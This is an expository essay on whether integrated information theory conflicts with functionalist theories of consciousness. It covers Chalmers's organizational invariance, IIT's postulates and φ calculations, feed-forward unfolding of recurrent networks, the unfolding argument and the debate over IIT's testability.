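# Integrated information theory against organizational invariance: what it denies of functionalist theories of consciousness

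## Functional organization, organizational invariance and integrated information

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a headache. Most people who study the subject agree that experience depends in some regular way on physical systems such as brains, but they disagree about which physical facts it depends on. Functionalists hold that it depends on how a system's parts affect one another and respond to the outside world, whatever the parts are made of, so a silicon machine could in principle share a person's experiences. Integrated information theory (IIT), whose first version the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published in 2004, holds that experience depends on a system's physical power over its own past and future states. Under IIT, two machines can do the same job while only one of them is conscious.

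Whether that conflicts with functionalism depends on how much the two machines have in common. Doing "the same job" may mean only giving the same answers to the same questions, or it may mean matching in every part and every link between parts. Functionalists disagree about how closely two machines must match to have the same experience, so an example that counts against one functionalist's view may not count against another's.

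### Chalmers's principle

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the functionalist position an unusually exact form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defines a functional organization as an abstract pattern of causal interaction. It is specified by the number of components, the number of states each component can take, and the dependencies between states. These dependencies determine how each component's next state follows from the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs follow from the component states. The specification leaves open what the components are made of. A physical system realizes the organization if it can be divided into the right number of parts, with the right number of states, whose causal dependencies match the abstract ones. A brain realizes one such organization at the level of its neurons, and a suitable array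 of silicon chips might realize the same one.

A system can be divided into components in many ways, so it has many functional organizations. If we treat a brain's two hemispheres as two interacting components, the resulting organization is very simple, and all sorts of unconscious things might share it. Chalmers therefore restricts his principle to organization at a "fine enough grain", meaning one that determines the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. For the brain he expects the neural level to suffice, though a coarser one might also work. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at this grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. Chalmers adds the second condition because a sleeping twin has the same wiring as its waking sibling but not the same experiences. The principle of organizational invariance states that any functional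 isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to that system's.

Organizational invariance is a claim about the laws of nature. Chalmers grants that one can coherently imagine an isomorph of a conscious person that has no experience (absent qualia) or sees blue where the person sees red (inverted qualia), qualia being the felt qualities of experience. Such cases may even be logically possible, but he claims that the laws of the actual world rule them out. He compares a critic who appeals only to conceivability to someone who tries to refute Einstein by imagining a universe without relativity. His view, nonreductive functionalism, holds that organization determines experience by natural law, and it leaves open whether experience is something over and above the organization. A critic who wants to overturn it needs some reason to think that real isomorphs would differ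 in experience, which IIT might supply if it is true.

Intuition alone cannot settle whether functional organization is sufficient for consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China reproducing the functional organization of a brain, and thought it bizarre that a group mind should result. Chalmers answers that it is equally counterintuitive that a mass of neurons should give rise to experience, yet it does. In his own arguments, he imagines chips replacing neurons one at a time, and contends that it is implausible that a rational person's experience would fade or switch without that person being able to notice.

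The principle of organizational invariance implies that systems with the same functional organization have the same experience, but it allows systems with different organizations to have the same experience too. It also leaves open which organizations give rise to experience. Chalmers treats the principle as a constraint on a future fundamental theory, which should entail it. IIT is a candidate for such a theory, but its proponents do not accept the constraint.

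### Three grades of sameness

Two systems have the same input-output behaviour if the same sequence of inputs always produces the same outputs in both. A calculator that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up the product in a stored table have the same input-output behaviour, but may have nothing else in common.

They have the same state transitions if, in addition, their global states match one to one and follow one another in the same order. For example, two controllers for a four-phase traffic light might each consist of two switches. One codes the phases as 00, 01, 10, 11 and the other as 00, 01, 11, 10. Both go through the phases in the same order, but they work differently inside. Under the first coding, the right-hand switch flips at every step regardless of the left-hand one, whereas under the second, each switch's next position depends entirely on the other's current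 position.

Two systems have the same component organization if their parts also match one to one and depend on each other in the same way, as when every chip in a silicon network responds to its neighbours exactly as the corresponding neuron responds in a brain. Systems that share a component organization, as functional isomorphs do, also share behaviour and state transitions. Two machines that match only in behaviour, or only in behaviour and state transitions, therefore cannot refute organizational invariance, however much their experiences differ. They can still refute a cruder functionalism based on behaviour or sequences of global states.

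Read literally, the "fine enough grain" clause would make the two traffic-light controllers isomorphs, because describing each as a single component with four states is enough to fix its behaviour. But Chalmers defines organization by the interaction of components, and his examples concern brains matched neuron for neuron. It is therefore fairer to test IIT against the stricter reading, on which the working parts themselves must correspond.

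### Computational functionalism and two theories of consciousness

Much present-day functionalism is computational. Computational functionalism is the thesis that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, but Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, states it as a claim of sufficiency only. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents several scientific theories, on a computational functionalist reading, as claims of both necessity and sufficiency. The difference matters here because a rival theory might be incompatible with one claim but not the other.

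Global workspace theory is one theory that can be read that way. In this theory, the mind consists of specialized subsystems, such as those for vision, memory and speech, linked by a shared workspace of limited capacity. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and so becomes available to the subsystems in general.

Higher-order theories start from the observation that people can register things without being aware of them. These theories hold that a perception or thought is conscious when the mind that has it also represents itself as having it. Versions differ over whether the higher-order representation resembles a thought or a perception.

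Neither theory requires a position on hardware. A neuroscientist can hold that the workspace explains which information people are conscious of and remain agnostic about whether a machine with a workspace would be conscious. The position becomes functionalist when someone adds that the architecture would be enough for consciousness in any material.

Three terms distinguish these commitments. A theory *requires* a feature if it implies that nothing is conscious without that feature. It treats the feature as *sufficient* if it implies that everything with the feature is conscious, and it *forbids* the feature if it implies that nothing with it is conscious. By analogy, an ordinary theory of fire requires oxygen but does not treat it as sufficient. Denying that a workspace suffices for consciousness means holding that some system could have a workspace and lack experience. Forbidding a workspace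 is a far stronger claim, since it means holding that every system with one lacks experience. Denying that a workspace is required means holding that something could be conscious without one.

### From axioms to postulates

IIT begins with experience and works towards the physical world, whereas most theories of consciousness begin with brains or behaviour. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version. It lists properties that it takes to be true of every conceivable experience, called axioms, and pairs each with a postulate, which is a requirement on the physical substrate of experience. Here, to exist physically means only to have cause-effect power, the capacity to be affected by things and to affect them.

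| Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: its physical substrate... |
|---|---|
| exists (existence) | has cause-effect power |
| exists for itself (intrinsicality) | has that power over itself |
| is this specific one (information) | picks out one particular cause state and one effect state |
| is a unified whole (integration) | picks them out as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts |
| is definite, with nothing more or less in it (exclusion) | is one definite set of units at one definite grain |
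| has structure (composition) | contains subsets whose causes and effects overlap to form a structure |

Albantakis and colleagues hold that the postulates are together necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They argue that the postulates are necessary because no one can conceive of an experience that lacks any of the listed properties, and sufficient because an experience could conceivably lack any other candidate property, such as a sense of self or the flow of time.

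A functionalist will resist the move from the left-hand column to the right. They can agree that every experience is unified but explain the unity by how a workspace shares information, without appealing to physical irreducibility. Albantakis and colleagues describe the move as an inference to a good explanation, which is weaker than a deduction, so the certainty they claim for the axioms does not carry over to the postulates. Some axioms are also less secure than others. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to much of the theory, but in *Integrated information theory* they regard exclusion as a reasonable assumption that introspection does not make obvious.

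### Measuring irreducibility

Applying the postulates requires a complete causal description of a set of units. To obtain one, an experimenter who could put the units into any combination of states would record, for each combination, the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities form the system's transition probability matrix. With two on-off units it has four rows and four columns, and with *n* such units it has 2ⁿ of each. The probabilities are interventional, meaning that they describe what would happen if someone imposed each state, including states that the system never enters when left alone. Units outside the candidate set serve only as background conditions.

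The analysis then takes the system in its current state, *s*, and finds the effect state that *s* most strongly selects. The strength of selection is the intrinsic information, p(e | s) · log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ], where p(e | s) is the probability that *s* leads to state *e* and p(e) is the average probability of *e* over all possible starting states, weighted equally. The logarithm measures how far *s* raises the probability of *e* above this average. The factor in front lowers the value when the system spreads its power over many outcomes instead of concentrating it on one. A parallel calculation selects a cause state, *c*. The unit is the "ibit", for intrinsic bit.

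Next comes the test of integration. The analyst divides the system into parts and severs the parts' inputs, outputs or both, substituting random noise for the severed influences. If the selected cause and effect become less probable, the whole was doing something that the separated parts cannot. For a cut θ, with pθ standing for probabilities after the cut, the losses are:

φe(θ) = p(e | s) · log₂ [ p(e | s) / pθ(e | s) ]

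φc(θ) = p(c | s) · log₂ [ p(s | c) / pθ(s | c) ]

φs(θ) = the smaller of φe(θ) and φc(θ)

Negative logarithms count as zero. In the cause formula, p(s | c) is the probability that *c* leads to *s*, and p(c | s) is the probability that *c* preceded *s*, given equal prior odds for all past states. The system integrated information, φs, is the loss at the least damaging cut:

φs = φs(θ′), where θ′ is the cut with the lowest φs(θ) / N(θ)

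Here N(θ) is the largest number of unit-to-unit connections that the cut could affect. Without dividing by N(θ), the search would tend to choose cuts that separate single units, because those cuts affect few connections. The division lets the search find the boundary between, say, two large clusters that are only weakly connected to each other. It is used only to choose the cut, and φs is the undivided loss. If several cuts tie for the lowest ratio, Albantakis and colleagues take the one with the largest undivided loss.

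### Two units that copy each other

Let A and B be two on-off units. At every step, each unit takes the state the other just had. If A is now on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on, and the previous state must have been the same. Averaged over the four possible starting states, each next state has a probability of 1/4. So the pair's intrinsic information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits for both the effect and the cause.

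Cutting the influence of B on A makes A's two possible next states equally likely, while B's next state remains certain. The probability of the selected effect therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. Cutting the influence of A on B causes the same loss. Cutting both influences makes each unit's two possible next states equally likely, so the probability falls to 1/4 and the loss is 2 ibits. The figures are the same on the cause side.

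IIT compares the cuts by dividing the φs of each by the number of connections it can affect. A one-way cut can affect one connection and has a ratio of 1/1, and the two-way cut can affect two and has a ratio of 2/2, so all three cuts tie. The tie rule picks the two-way cut, which makes φs 2 ibits. A different tie rule would give 1, as one might expect if the weakest connection determined how integrated the system is. The rule is an established part of the formalism, however, and *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) also prescribes minimizing the ratio and then taking the largest φs among the minimizers.

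In a one-way pair, by contrast, B still copies A, but A takes its state from something outside the pair. Cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, because B had none. The probabilities before and after this cut are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0. No cut can make a smaller difference, so φs is zero, even though B tracks A perfectly. φs is also zero in any system of several units in which at least one unit cannot influence some other unit, directly or indirectly.

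Albantakis and colleagues analyze a larger system similar to the mutual pair, a ring of six units in which each copies the one before it with a little noise. The steps above give that ring a φs of about 1.75 ibits, close to their published value of 1.74. The value is below 2 because of the noise. These figures use the IIT 4.0 definition of φs. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) revises that definition by adding a term for what it calls intrinsic differentiation.

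### Exclusion and the choice of grain

Under the exclusion postulate, a set of units is conscious only if it is a complex, meaning that its φs exceeds that of every other set sharing a unit with it. A positive φs is not enough, because many overlapping sets can have one at once. In one three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, two of the units together have a φs of 0.17 ibits, all three together have 0.13, and one member of the pair has 0.04 alone. The pair is therefore the complex, and the trio has no experience of its own, not even a fainter one. In the copying example, neither A nor B alone has any power over itself, so the two together form a complex unless a larger set that includes them has a higher φs.

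That proviso has the odd consequence that whether a set of units is conscious can depend on its surroundings, because a more strongly integrated set might form around it and displace it. Barrett and colleagues report an objection from the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that experience is intrinsic. They reply that intrinsicality requires only that experience not depend on any outside observer's point of view, and that outside matter may still make a difference. This reply removes the contradiction, but the theory still makes consciousness depend on surroundings in a way that a functionalist who looks only inside the system would not expect.

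The same comparison of φs determines the grain of description. One can describe a brain in terms of molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, with time steps of a millisecond or a second, and with two possible states for each unit or two hundred. Each description yields its own transition probabilities and its own φs, and IIT selects the one with the greatest φs. Finer units can form a coarser "macro" unit only if they are more integrated together than any system defined from a part of them. Otherwise, an analyst could create integration simply by grouping weakly integrated units. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) predicts that the units of a complex will typically be macro units, each containing many micro units. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* finds that, under the revised φs, whether the coarser description has the greater φs depends on how deterministic the system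 is.

Nobody has carried out this search for a real brain, and Barrett and colleagues argue that for real physical systems its result is not even well defined. The formulas need the probability of the next state given the present state alone. Under some choices of grain, a system's future also depends on its earlier states, so the present state does not determine that probability. Because the theory compares every grain, one such grain is enough to leave the comparison undefined. For small circuits, φs has an exact value as long as their units are treated as indivisible and their steps as discrete. IIT's verdicts about brains and computers rest on reasoning about architecture, so they deserve less confidence.

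### The Φ-structure and the identity with experience

In IIT, identifying a complex establishes where there is an experience, and analyzing its subsets of units establishes what that experience is like. A subset contributes a *distinction* if it irreducibly specifies a cause and an effect within the complex, and these agree with the cause and effect states of the complex as a whole. *Relations* hold between distinctions whose causes or effects fall on the same units in the same states. Together, the distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure, or Φ-structure. Each distinction and relation has an integrated information value, and the sum of these values is the structure integrated information, Φ.

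The mutual pair is small enough that Φ can be calculated by hand. Unit A, being on, specifies that B was on and will be on, which makes one distinction worth 1 ibit. Unit B, being off, does the same for A. Together, the units specify nothing beyond what each specifies alone, so they add no third distinction. Each distinction's cause and effect are the same unit in the same state, and this overlap counts as a relation worth another ibit. Φ is therefore 4. The same calculation for the noisy six-unit ring reproduces the published figure of 7.65.

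The ring also shows how much φs and Φ can differ. It is an integrated whole, but it has little structure because only its single units contribute distinctions. Albantakis and colleagues compare it with a lattice of six units with varied and overlapping connections. The lattice has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

The last step in IIT is to claim that an experience is identical to the Φ-structure of a complex in its current state. The form of the structure accounts for the quality of the experience, and Φ is the quantity of the experience. If the identity holds, two systems with different Φ-structures have different experiences, no matter what else they share.

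If the units of two complexes match one to one, with the same transition probabilities and the same current state, the complexes have the same Φ-structure whether they are made of silicon or living tissue, because the calculation uses nothing else about the units. To that extent, IIT is consistent with Chalmers's view. The two differ over which parts count as components. Chalmers's definition allows any division of a system that is fine enough to determine its behaviour, while IIT counts only the division on which φs is greatest. A machine might therefore reproduce a brain's organization under a division that Chalmers allows, while its φs is greatest over quite different parts with different links between them. According to IIT, this functional isomorph of a conscious brain could have a different experience or none.

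## A recurrent network and a feed-forward network that behaves identically

Systems with the same input-output behaviour can differ in almost every other respect, including whether their wiring contains loops. A recurrent network has physical loops that let its parts affect one another in both directions, while a feed-forward network passes signals only one way. With enough parts, an engineer could build a feed-forward copy of any recurrent network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over as many steps as desired. IIT implies that the original may be conscious but the copy cannot be, and its critics reply that no experiment could ever confirm this.

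### Unrolling a small network in time

Suppose that a button and two on-off units, A and B, control a lamp. A is on if the button or B was on at the previous step, and off otherwise. B copies A's previous state, and the lamp shines whenever B is on. Both units start in the off state. Pressing the button once, at step 0, turns A on at step 1 and B on at step 2, after which B turns A on again. The pulse keeps circulating between the two units, so the lamp flashes at every even step from step 2 on.

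The loop works as a memory. The lamp is on if someone pressed the button two steps ago, or four, or six, and so on back to the start. A feed-forward network can hold the same information in a chain. Let unit D1 copy the button, D2 copy D1, and so on up to D5, so that each unit holds the button's state from one step further back. A sixth unit turns the lamp on if D1, D3 or D5 was on at the previous step. No signal ever returns to a unit that it has left. After a single press at step 0, the two networks behave as follows:

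| Step | Unit holding the pulse in the loop | Unit holding the press in the chain | Lamp of the recurrent network | Lamp of the feed-forward copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D1 | off | off |
| 2 | B | D2 | on | on |
| 3 | A | D3 | off | off |
| 4 | B | D4 | on | on |
| 5 | A | D5 | off | off |
| 6 | B | none | on | on |
| 7 | A | none | off | off |
| 8 | B | none | on | off |

The lamps agree up to step 7 for every pattern of presses. At step 8 they can differ, because a press at step 0 has left the chain by then. Adding two units to the chain would add one more flash, so a finite chain can match the loop for any fixed period if it is long enough, but not forever.

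### Why the copy has no integrated information

While the button and both units are off, A and B work like the two units that copy each other in the previous section. A takes its next state from B alone, and because A is off now, the button must also have been off a step ago. The φs of A and B together is therefore 2 ibits. No larger set that includes them has a higher φs, because the button receives nothing from the pair and the lamp sends nothing back.

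In the chain, none of the other five units affects D1, so the six units together have a φs of zero, like the earlier one-way pair. Without D1, the remaining five units also have a φs of zero, because none of them affects D2. Every set of two or more units has a member furthest upstream that nothing else in the set can influence, and no single unit affects itself. The network therefore contains no complex. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which introduced IIT 3.0, gives the same argument for feed-forward systems in general. The input layer has no causes within the system and the output layer has no effects within it, and removing both leaves new outer layers with the same defects.

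This result treats the units as indivisible. A real electronic delay unit may contain small loops that hold its state steady, and under IIT each loop might count as a tiny complex, but none of these complexes would extend across the network.

### The matched pair of 2014 and the Turing test

Oizumi and colleagues constructed a larger pair in the same way. Their recurrent network forms a complex in every state. In the state they analyzed, its Φmax, an older measure of a system's irreducibility, is 0.76. It also has 17 "concepts", the forerunners of the distinctions in IIT 4.0. To copy the network, they replaced its loops with chains that carry the past states of units forward, which took many more units and connections. The copy gives the same outputs as the original for at least four time steps, which covers 9⁴ = 6,561 possible input sequences. The copy's extra layers would slow its responses,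 so Oizumi and colleagues assumed that signals pass through its early layers faster than through the original.

Proponents of integrated information theory call the feed-forward copy a true "zombie" because it behaves like a conscious system but has no experience. Philosophers usually use that word for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person, atom for atom, but has no experience. The feed-forward copy differs physically from the original, so its lack of experience would be compatible with physicalism.

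Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply the point to the human brain. A feed-forward system could in principle reproduce a brain's input-output behaviour for a limited number of steps. It would converse well enough to pass the Turing test, yet its Φ would be zero. They conclude that passing a Turing test cannot be sufficient for consciousness. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, generalize this into a contrast between "being" and "doing". They cite a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which they take to imply that systems without feedback can perform any sort of computation.

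Tononi and Koch still regard behaviour as a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms. Oizumi and colleagues suggest that natural selection would favour integrated networks because they need fewer units and less wiring than feed-forward equivalents and learn more flexibly. Engineers are not under the same pressure, so if IIT is true, a machine could behave like a conscious organism without having experience. This is not evidence that any machine does. The claim that the feed-forward copy lacks experience rests entirely on IIT's postulates, not on observation.

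### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn the construction against IIT. Their target is the whole class of causal structure theories, which make consciousness depend on how a system's parts physically interact. Another member of the class is recurrent processing theory, on which a visual stimulus becomes conscious when feedback from later visual areas reaches earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

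1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on people's reports about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment that relies on physical measurement can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
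4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they want to discover.

The first premise reflects ordinary laboratory practice. In a binocular rivalry experiment, for example, each eye sees a different picture, and the participant presses buttons to report which one they are conscious of from moment to moment. The pictures are inputs and the button presses are outputs. Doerig and colleagues also treat stimulation by electrodes or magnetic pulses as an input, so the argument covers experiments that intervene on the brain.

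A feed-forward copy of the participant would press the same buttons at the same times. If defenders of a causal structure theory accept that the copy is conscious, their theory is false, because it implies that the copy is not conscious. If they deny it, no observation supports them, since the copy's reports are the same as the participant's. They can appeal only to the theory itself, which is circular. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. They add that, for the same reason, researchers could not choose between rival causal structure theories or between versions of φ.

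They also apply the argument to part of a brain. Suppose that surgeons replace a patient's sound-processing areas with a feed-forward implant that responds to the same incoming nerve impulses with the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain works as before, and the patient still talks about the music of the rain. A causal structure theorist has to say either that the patient's hearing is still conscious or that it has changed without the patient ever showing it.

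The argument against IIT holds despite the limit on the number of steps. A longer experiment would reveal a difference between a given copy and the original, as step 8 does for the copy of the lamp circuit, but someone could then build a copy with longer chains. Doerig and colleagues need only one copy for each experiment, and it can be a different copy each time. Their real-world example, that both feed-forward and recurrent networks have learned to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, is less convincing. Two programs can reach similar scores without making the same moves in the same situations, so the example shows only that both kinds of network can do a hard task well, not that they can behave identically.

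### From feed-forward to recurrent

Unfolding produces systems that behave as if they were conscious although their φ is zero. The "vice versa" in the second premise refers to the converse construction, which gives a system a high φ however it behaves, even if it behaves like a person in dreamless sleep.

Doerig and colleagues begin with a feed-forward network that computes some function F in two stages, f₁ and then f₂. Between the stages they insert a recurrent device with high φ that applies a function g to the signal, followed by a feed-forward stage that applies the inverse, g⁻¹. Because g⁻¹ undoes g, the network still computes F. The device must give different outputs for different inputs, or the next stage could not recover the signal.

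A device with four units illustrates the cancellation. Two of them, P and Q, form a loop. P turns on if exactly one of the incoming signal and Q was on at the previous step, and Q copies P. Outside the loop, a third unit also copies Q at each step, and a fourth turns on if exactly one of P and the third unit was on at the previous step. P's state combines the signal with an earlier state of Q, and the third unit holds that same earlier state, so the fourth unit reproduces the signal exactly, two steps late.

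Doerig and colleagues describe a second way to build such a system. Inputs perturb a fixed recurrent network, called a reservoir, and a feed-forward network is trained to produce the required outputs from the reservoir's activity. In principle, the reservoir can have arbitrarily high φ. They then extend the argument from the amount of consciousness to its content. If IIT identifies a certain recurrent network with the smell of ham, one could insert that network into a system that takes part in a rivalry experiment and cancel its effect. The system would then report seeing a cat even though, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

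The construction works, but Doerig and colleagues treat the modified network as a single subject with the φ of the device. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, the device alone is the complex, and the stages that compute F and produce the report lie outside it. A defender of IIT can therefore deny that anyone is misreporting an experience, because an unconscious network reports a cat while a conscious device inside it smells ham. This reply is consistent, but it commits the defender to saying that a system may fluently report one experience while its only conscious part has a quite different one.

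### First-person evidence and brain measurements

Proponents of IIT have published a feed-forward copy themselves, so they can hardly deny that such copies are possible, and their replies to the unfolding argument mostly concern evidence. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues object that the argument presupposes a behaviourist or functionalist outlook. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes a defence of this kind, whose proponents accept the argument's statements only with the proviso "except for consciousness". They also consider it fair to use what scientists know about a human's internal structure when comparing the human with a black box. The proviso allows for a difference that outside measurements miss, but it gives no way to detect that difference, so it answers the charge that IIT is false better than the charge that IIT is untestable.

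Niccolò Negro defends a "phenomenology-first" approach to consciousness against one that admits only third-person data. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, makes the related objection that, under the unfolding argument, healthy adults cannot validate their reports by their own experience. Someone who says that they see red can confirm it by seeing red. If IIT is right, the feed-forward copy has no experience with which to confirm the same report. The two bodies of evidence would then differ, but only the person could tell. The copy would claim just as confidently to have checked, so a scientist with both transcripts would find no difference.

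Johannes Kleiner rejects the fourth premise, which bars brain activity from serving as an indicator of consciousness. He argues that the premises as they stand would cause trouble for almost every theory of consciousness, and that the argument fails without the fourth. Researchers already use brain measurements this way. Tononi and Koch describe an index of the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. It was high in every conscious person tested and fell in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Researchers validated the index against people's reports rather than assuming its meaning, so they can use it with patients who cannot speak. However, those tests were on human brains, so they give little guidance on how to read such an index in a network with entirely different wiring.

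One could also restrict the range of systems used to test theories. Marius Usher and others hold that scientists should test theories of consciousness on humans, combining neural, behavioural and first-person evidence, and not on systems very unlike us. Tononi and Koch similarly propose starting from one's own consciousness and moving on to other people, then monkeys, and only later machines. Theories in other sciences are often extended to remote cases in this way. But two theories can agree about every human case and still disagree about the feed-forward copy. Doerig and colleagues describe such a rival to IIT, suggesting that brains have high φ because recurrent wiring fits more processing into a small skull. In that case, φ would track consciousness in humans even if consciousness depended only on function. The human data that Tononi and Koch cite are compatible with both accounts.

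A more discriminating experiment would change the causal structure of a living brain without changing its activity. According to IIT, silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they can fire, and they stop contributing if a drug disables them. Albantakis mentions that researchers are now evaluating the claim that silent neurons contribute. But neural activity produces a subject's report. If the disabled neurons would have stayed silent until the report was over, and neurons influence one another only by firing, disabling them cannot change the report. If they would have fired in the meantime, a functionalist can explain a changed report by the missing activity. The problem of the unfolded copy therefore also arises within a single brain.

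Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, agree with their critics that first-person evidence is the central issue. They reject it as a foundation for a science of consciousness, because researchers can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They also argue that IIT undermines itself, because its axioms depend on reports about experience. If the same reports can accompany any experience or none, they reason, experience has no causal power and nobody can trust reports about it.

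This accusation is less persuasive than the point about measurement. IIT identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a complex, and in a human brain that complex may well help to produce the report. It can do so even if another mechanism could produce the same words, just as the gears of a working clock move its hands even when a stopped clock shows the same time. The analogy is limited, though, because anyone can check a clock against the sun, while a defender of IIT can check the copy's report only against IIT.

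### Extending the argument to other theories

Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalized unfolding into what they call the substitution argument. Ganesh (2021) quotes their definitions in *No Substitute for Functionalism*. An experiment produces a dataset, *o*. Researchers use one part of it, typically the reports, to infer what the subject is experiencing, inf(*o*). They apply the theory to another part, such as brain recordings, to derive a set of experiences the subject might be having, pred(*o*). The data falsify the theory if inf(*o*) is not in pred(*o*).

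A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same reports, but the theory predicts a different set of possible experiences for each system, and the two sets have no member in common. Replacing a recurrent network with its unfolded copy is one example. The experience inferred from the reports is the same for both systems, so it cannot belong to both sets, and the theory must be wrong about at least one system. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the data used for inference and the data used for prediction can vary independently, either every inference from reports is mistaken or the theory is already false. If the inference and the prediction depend strictly on each other, no experiment can produce a mismatch, so the theory is unfalsifiable.

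Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification of Causal Structure Theories for Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, write that the result applies to higher-order thought theory and the neuronal version of global workspace theory as well as IIT. They list the more general form of global workspace theory among the unfalsifiable theories. This conflicts with Doerig and colleagues, who exempt workspace and higher-order theories because these require certain functions but do not specify the wiring. To support the exemption, they sketch a feed-forward workspace in which each layer copies its contents to the next and other networks can read them at any layer. This makes information widely available without loops.

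The exemption protects workspace theory only against copies that preserve this broadcasting. A giant table listing the right output for every possible sequence of inputs would also reproduce a person's behaviour over a bounded period, and Albantakis asks what behaviour could show that such a table implements a workspace. A workspace theorist who denies that the table is conscious faces the same problem as a defender of IIT, because the table's reports match those of a conscious person. If the theorist instead calls the table conscious because of its behaviour, they no longer require a workspace inside the system. The unfolding argument therefore favours theories on which behaviour alone determines whether a system is conscious, and it challenges any theory, functionalist or not, that requires something particular to happen inside the system.

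Ganesh argues that one broad class of functionalist theories escapes. On these theories, experience depends on a system's abstract global states and the transitions between them, regardless of how the parts encode those states. Exchanging one network for another may therefore change the internal data without changing the prediction. But he assumes in his example that two networks with the same input-output behaviour always pass through corresponding abstract states. That is true only if one first merges all the states that no further input could distinguish, and the remaining states then contain no information beyond the input-output behaviour.

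### The 2025 exchange on whether IIT is scientific

The question of testability reached a wider public in September 2023, when more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They were responding to a large experiment on theories of consciousness by the Cogitate Consortium. According to The New York Times (2025), the critics argued that the experiment had not tested the fundamental aspects of IIT.

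*Nature Neuroscience* published three comments on the dispute in March 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argue that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) dismiss the letter as having "much fervor and little fact" and describe the dispute as "a clash of two paradigms". One is the dominant computational-functionalist paradigm, which they believe is in crisis. The other is their own "consciousness-first" paradigm, which starts from subjective experience and tries to account for it in objective, testable terms. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assess the charge of pseudoscience and look for lessons for the field.

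The two sides can misunderstand each other because some of IIT's claims can be tested more directly than others. IIT implies that the brain's capacity to integrate information should collapse when people lose consciousness, and an experiment could show that it doesn't. IIT also implies that a feed-forward copy of a person has no experience, and no report from the copy could confirm or refute that. If experiments supported the first claim, that would give some reason to believe the second, though less if a functionalist theory predicted the human results equally well. It is fair to describe the two sides as working in different paradigms, since they disagree about what the data are, but this doesn't help an outsider choose between them.

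Functionalists who assert that the copy is conscious also go beyond what they can observe. One would expect the same reports from a conscious system and from a device built to reproduce a conscious person's reports. Functionalists can say that they are judging the copy by the standard they apply to everyone else. Defenders of IIT can answer that we apply this standard to other people partly because we know that their brains resemble ours. The unfolding argument thus gives a reason to doubt that anyone could verify IIT's claim that the copy is not conscious, but no independent reason to think that it is conscious.

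### What the two networks have in common

The two lamp circuits share only their input-output behaviour, and only up to step 7. The recurrent circuit has two units and four global states, while the copy has six units and 64 states, so neither their states nor their parts match one to one. The same is true of the larger pair that Oizumi and colleagues built. If IIT is right, such pairs refute the view that input-output behaviour determines whether a system is conscious, at least for behaviour over a limited period. Feed-forward systems can also match a recurrent system's state transitions, as Hanson and Walker demonstrate with two tollbooth controllers, so a functionalist who appeals to state transitions instead faces the same problem. Chalmers's principle covers only systems with matching components, so it does not imply that the unfolded copy is conscious, and he could accept IIT's conclusion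 that it is not.

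## Three counters with the same states and transitions

The feed-forward copies in the previous section are larger than the networks they imitate and match them for only a limited number of steps. Albantakis and colleagues remove both differences in a set of three machines. Each machine has three on-off units and counts to eight, like a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. An input of 1 moves the machine to its next state, and an input of 0 leaves its state unchanged. The eighth 1 turns on the output and restarts the count.

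Each counter has three on-off units, which give it 2³ = 8 global states, and it passes through all eight in a single cycle. The counters therefore have the same input-output behaviour and the same state transitions. They differ in which pattern of units stands for each count, and so in how the units must affect one another to produce the next pattern.

Albantakis and colleagues analyze each machine at a count of one. The names in the table are only for convenience.

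| Counter | φs of all three units | Complexes | Φ-structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 2 ibits | one, with three units | six distinctions, many relations, Φ = 21.01 |
| Sparse | 2 ibits | one, with three units | fewer distinctions and relations, Φ = 3.64 |
| One-way | 0 | three, with one unit each | minimal structures with low Φ |

Under IIT, the rich and sparse counters have different experiences. The rich counter has nearly six times as much experience as the sparse one, even though their φs is the same. The one-way counter as a whole has no experience.

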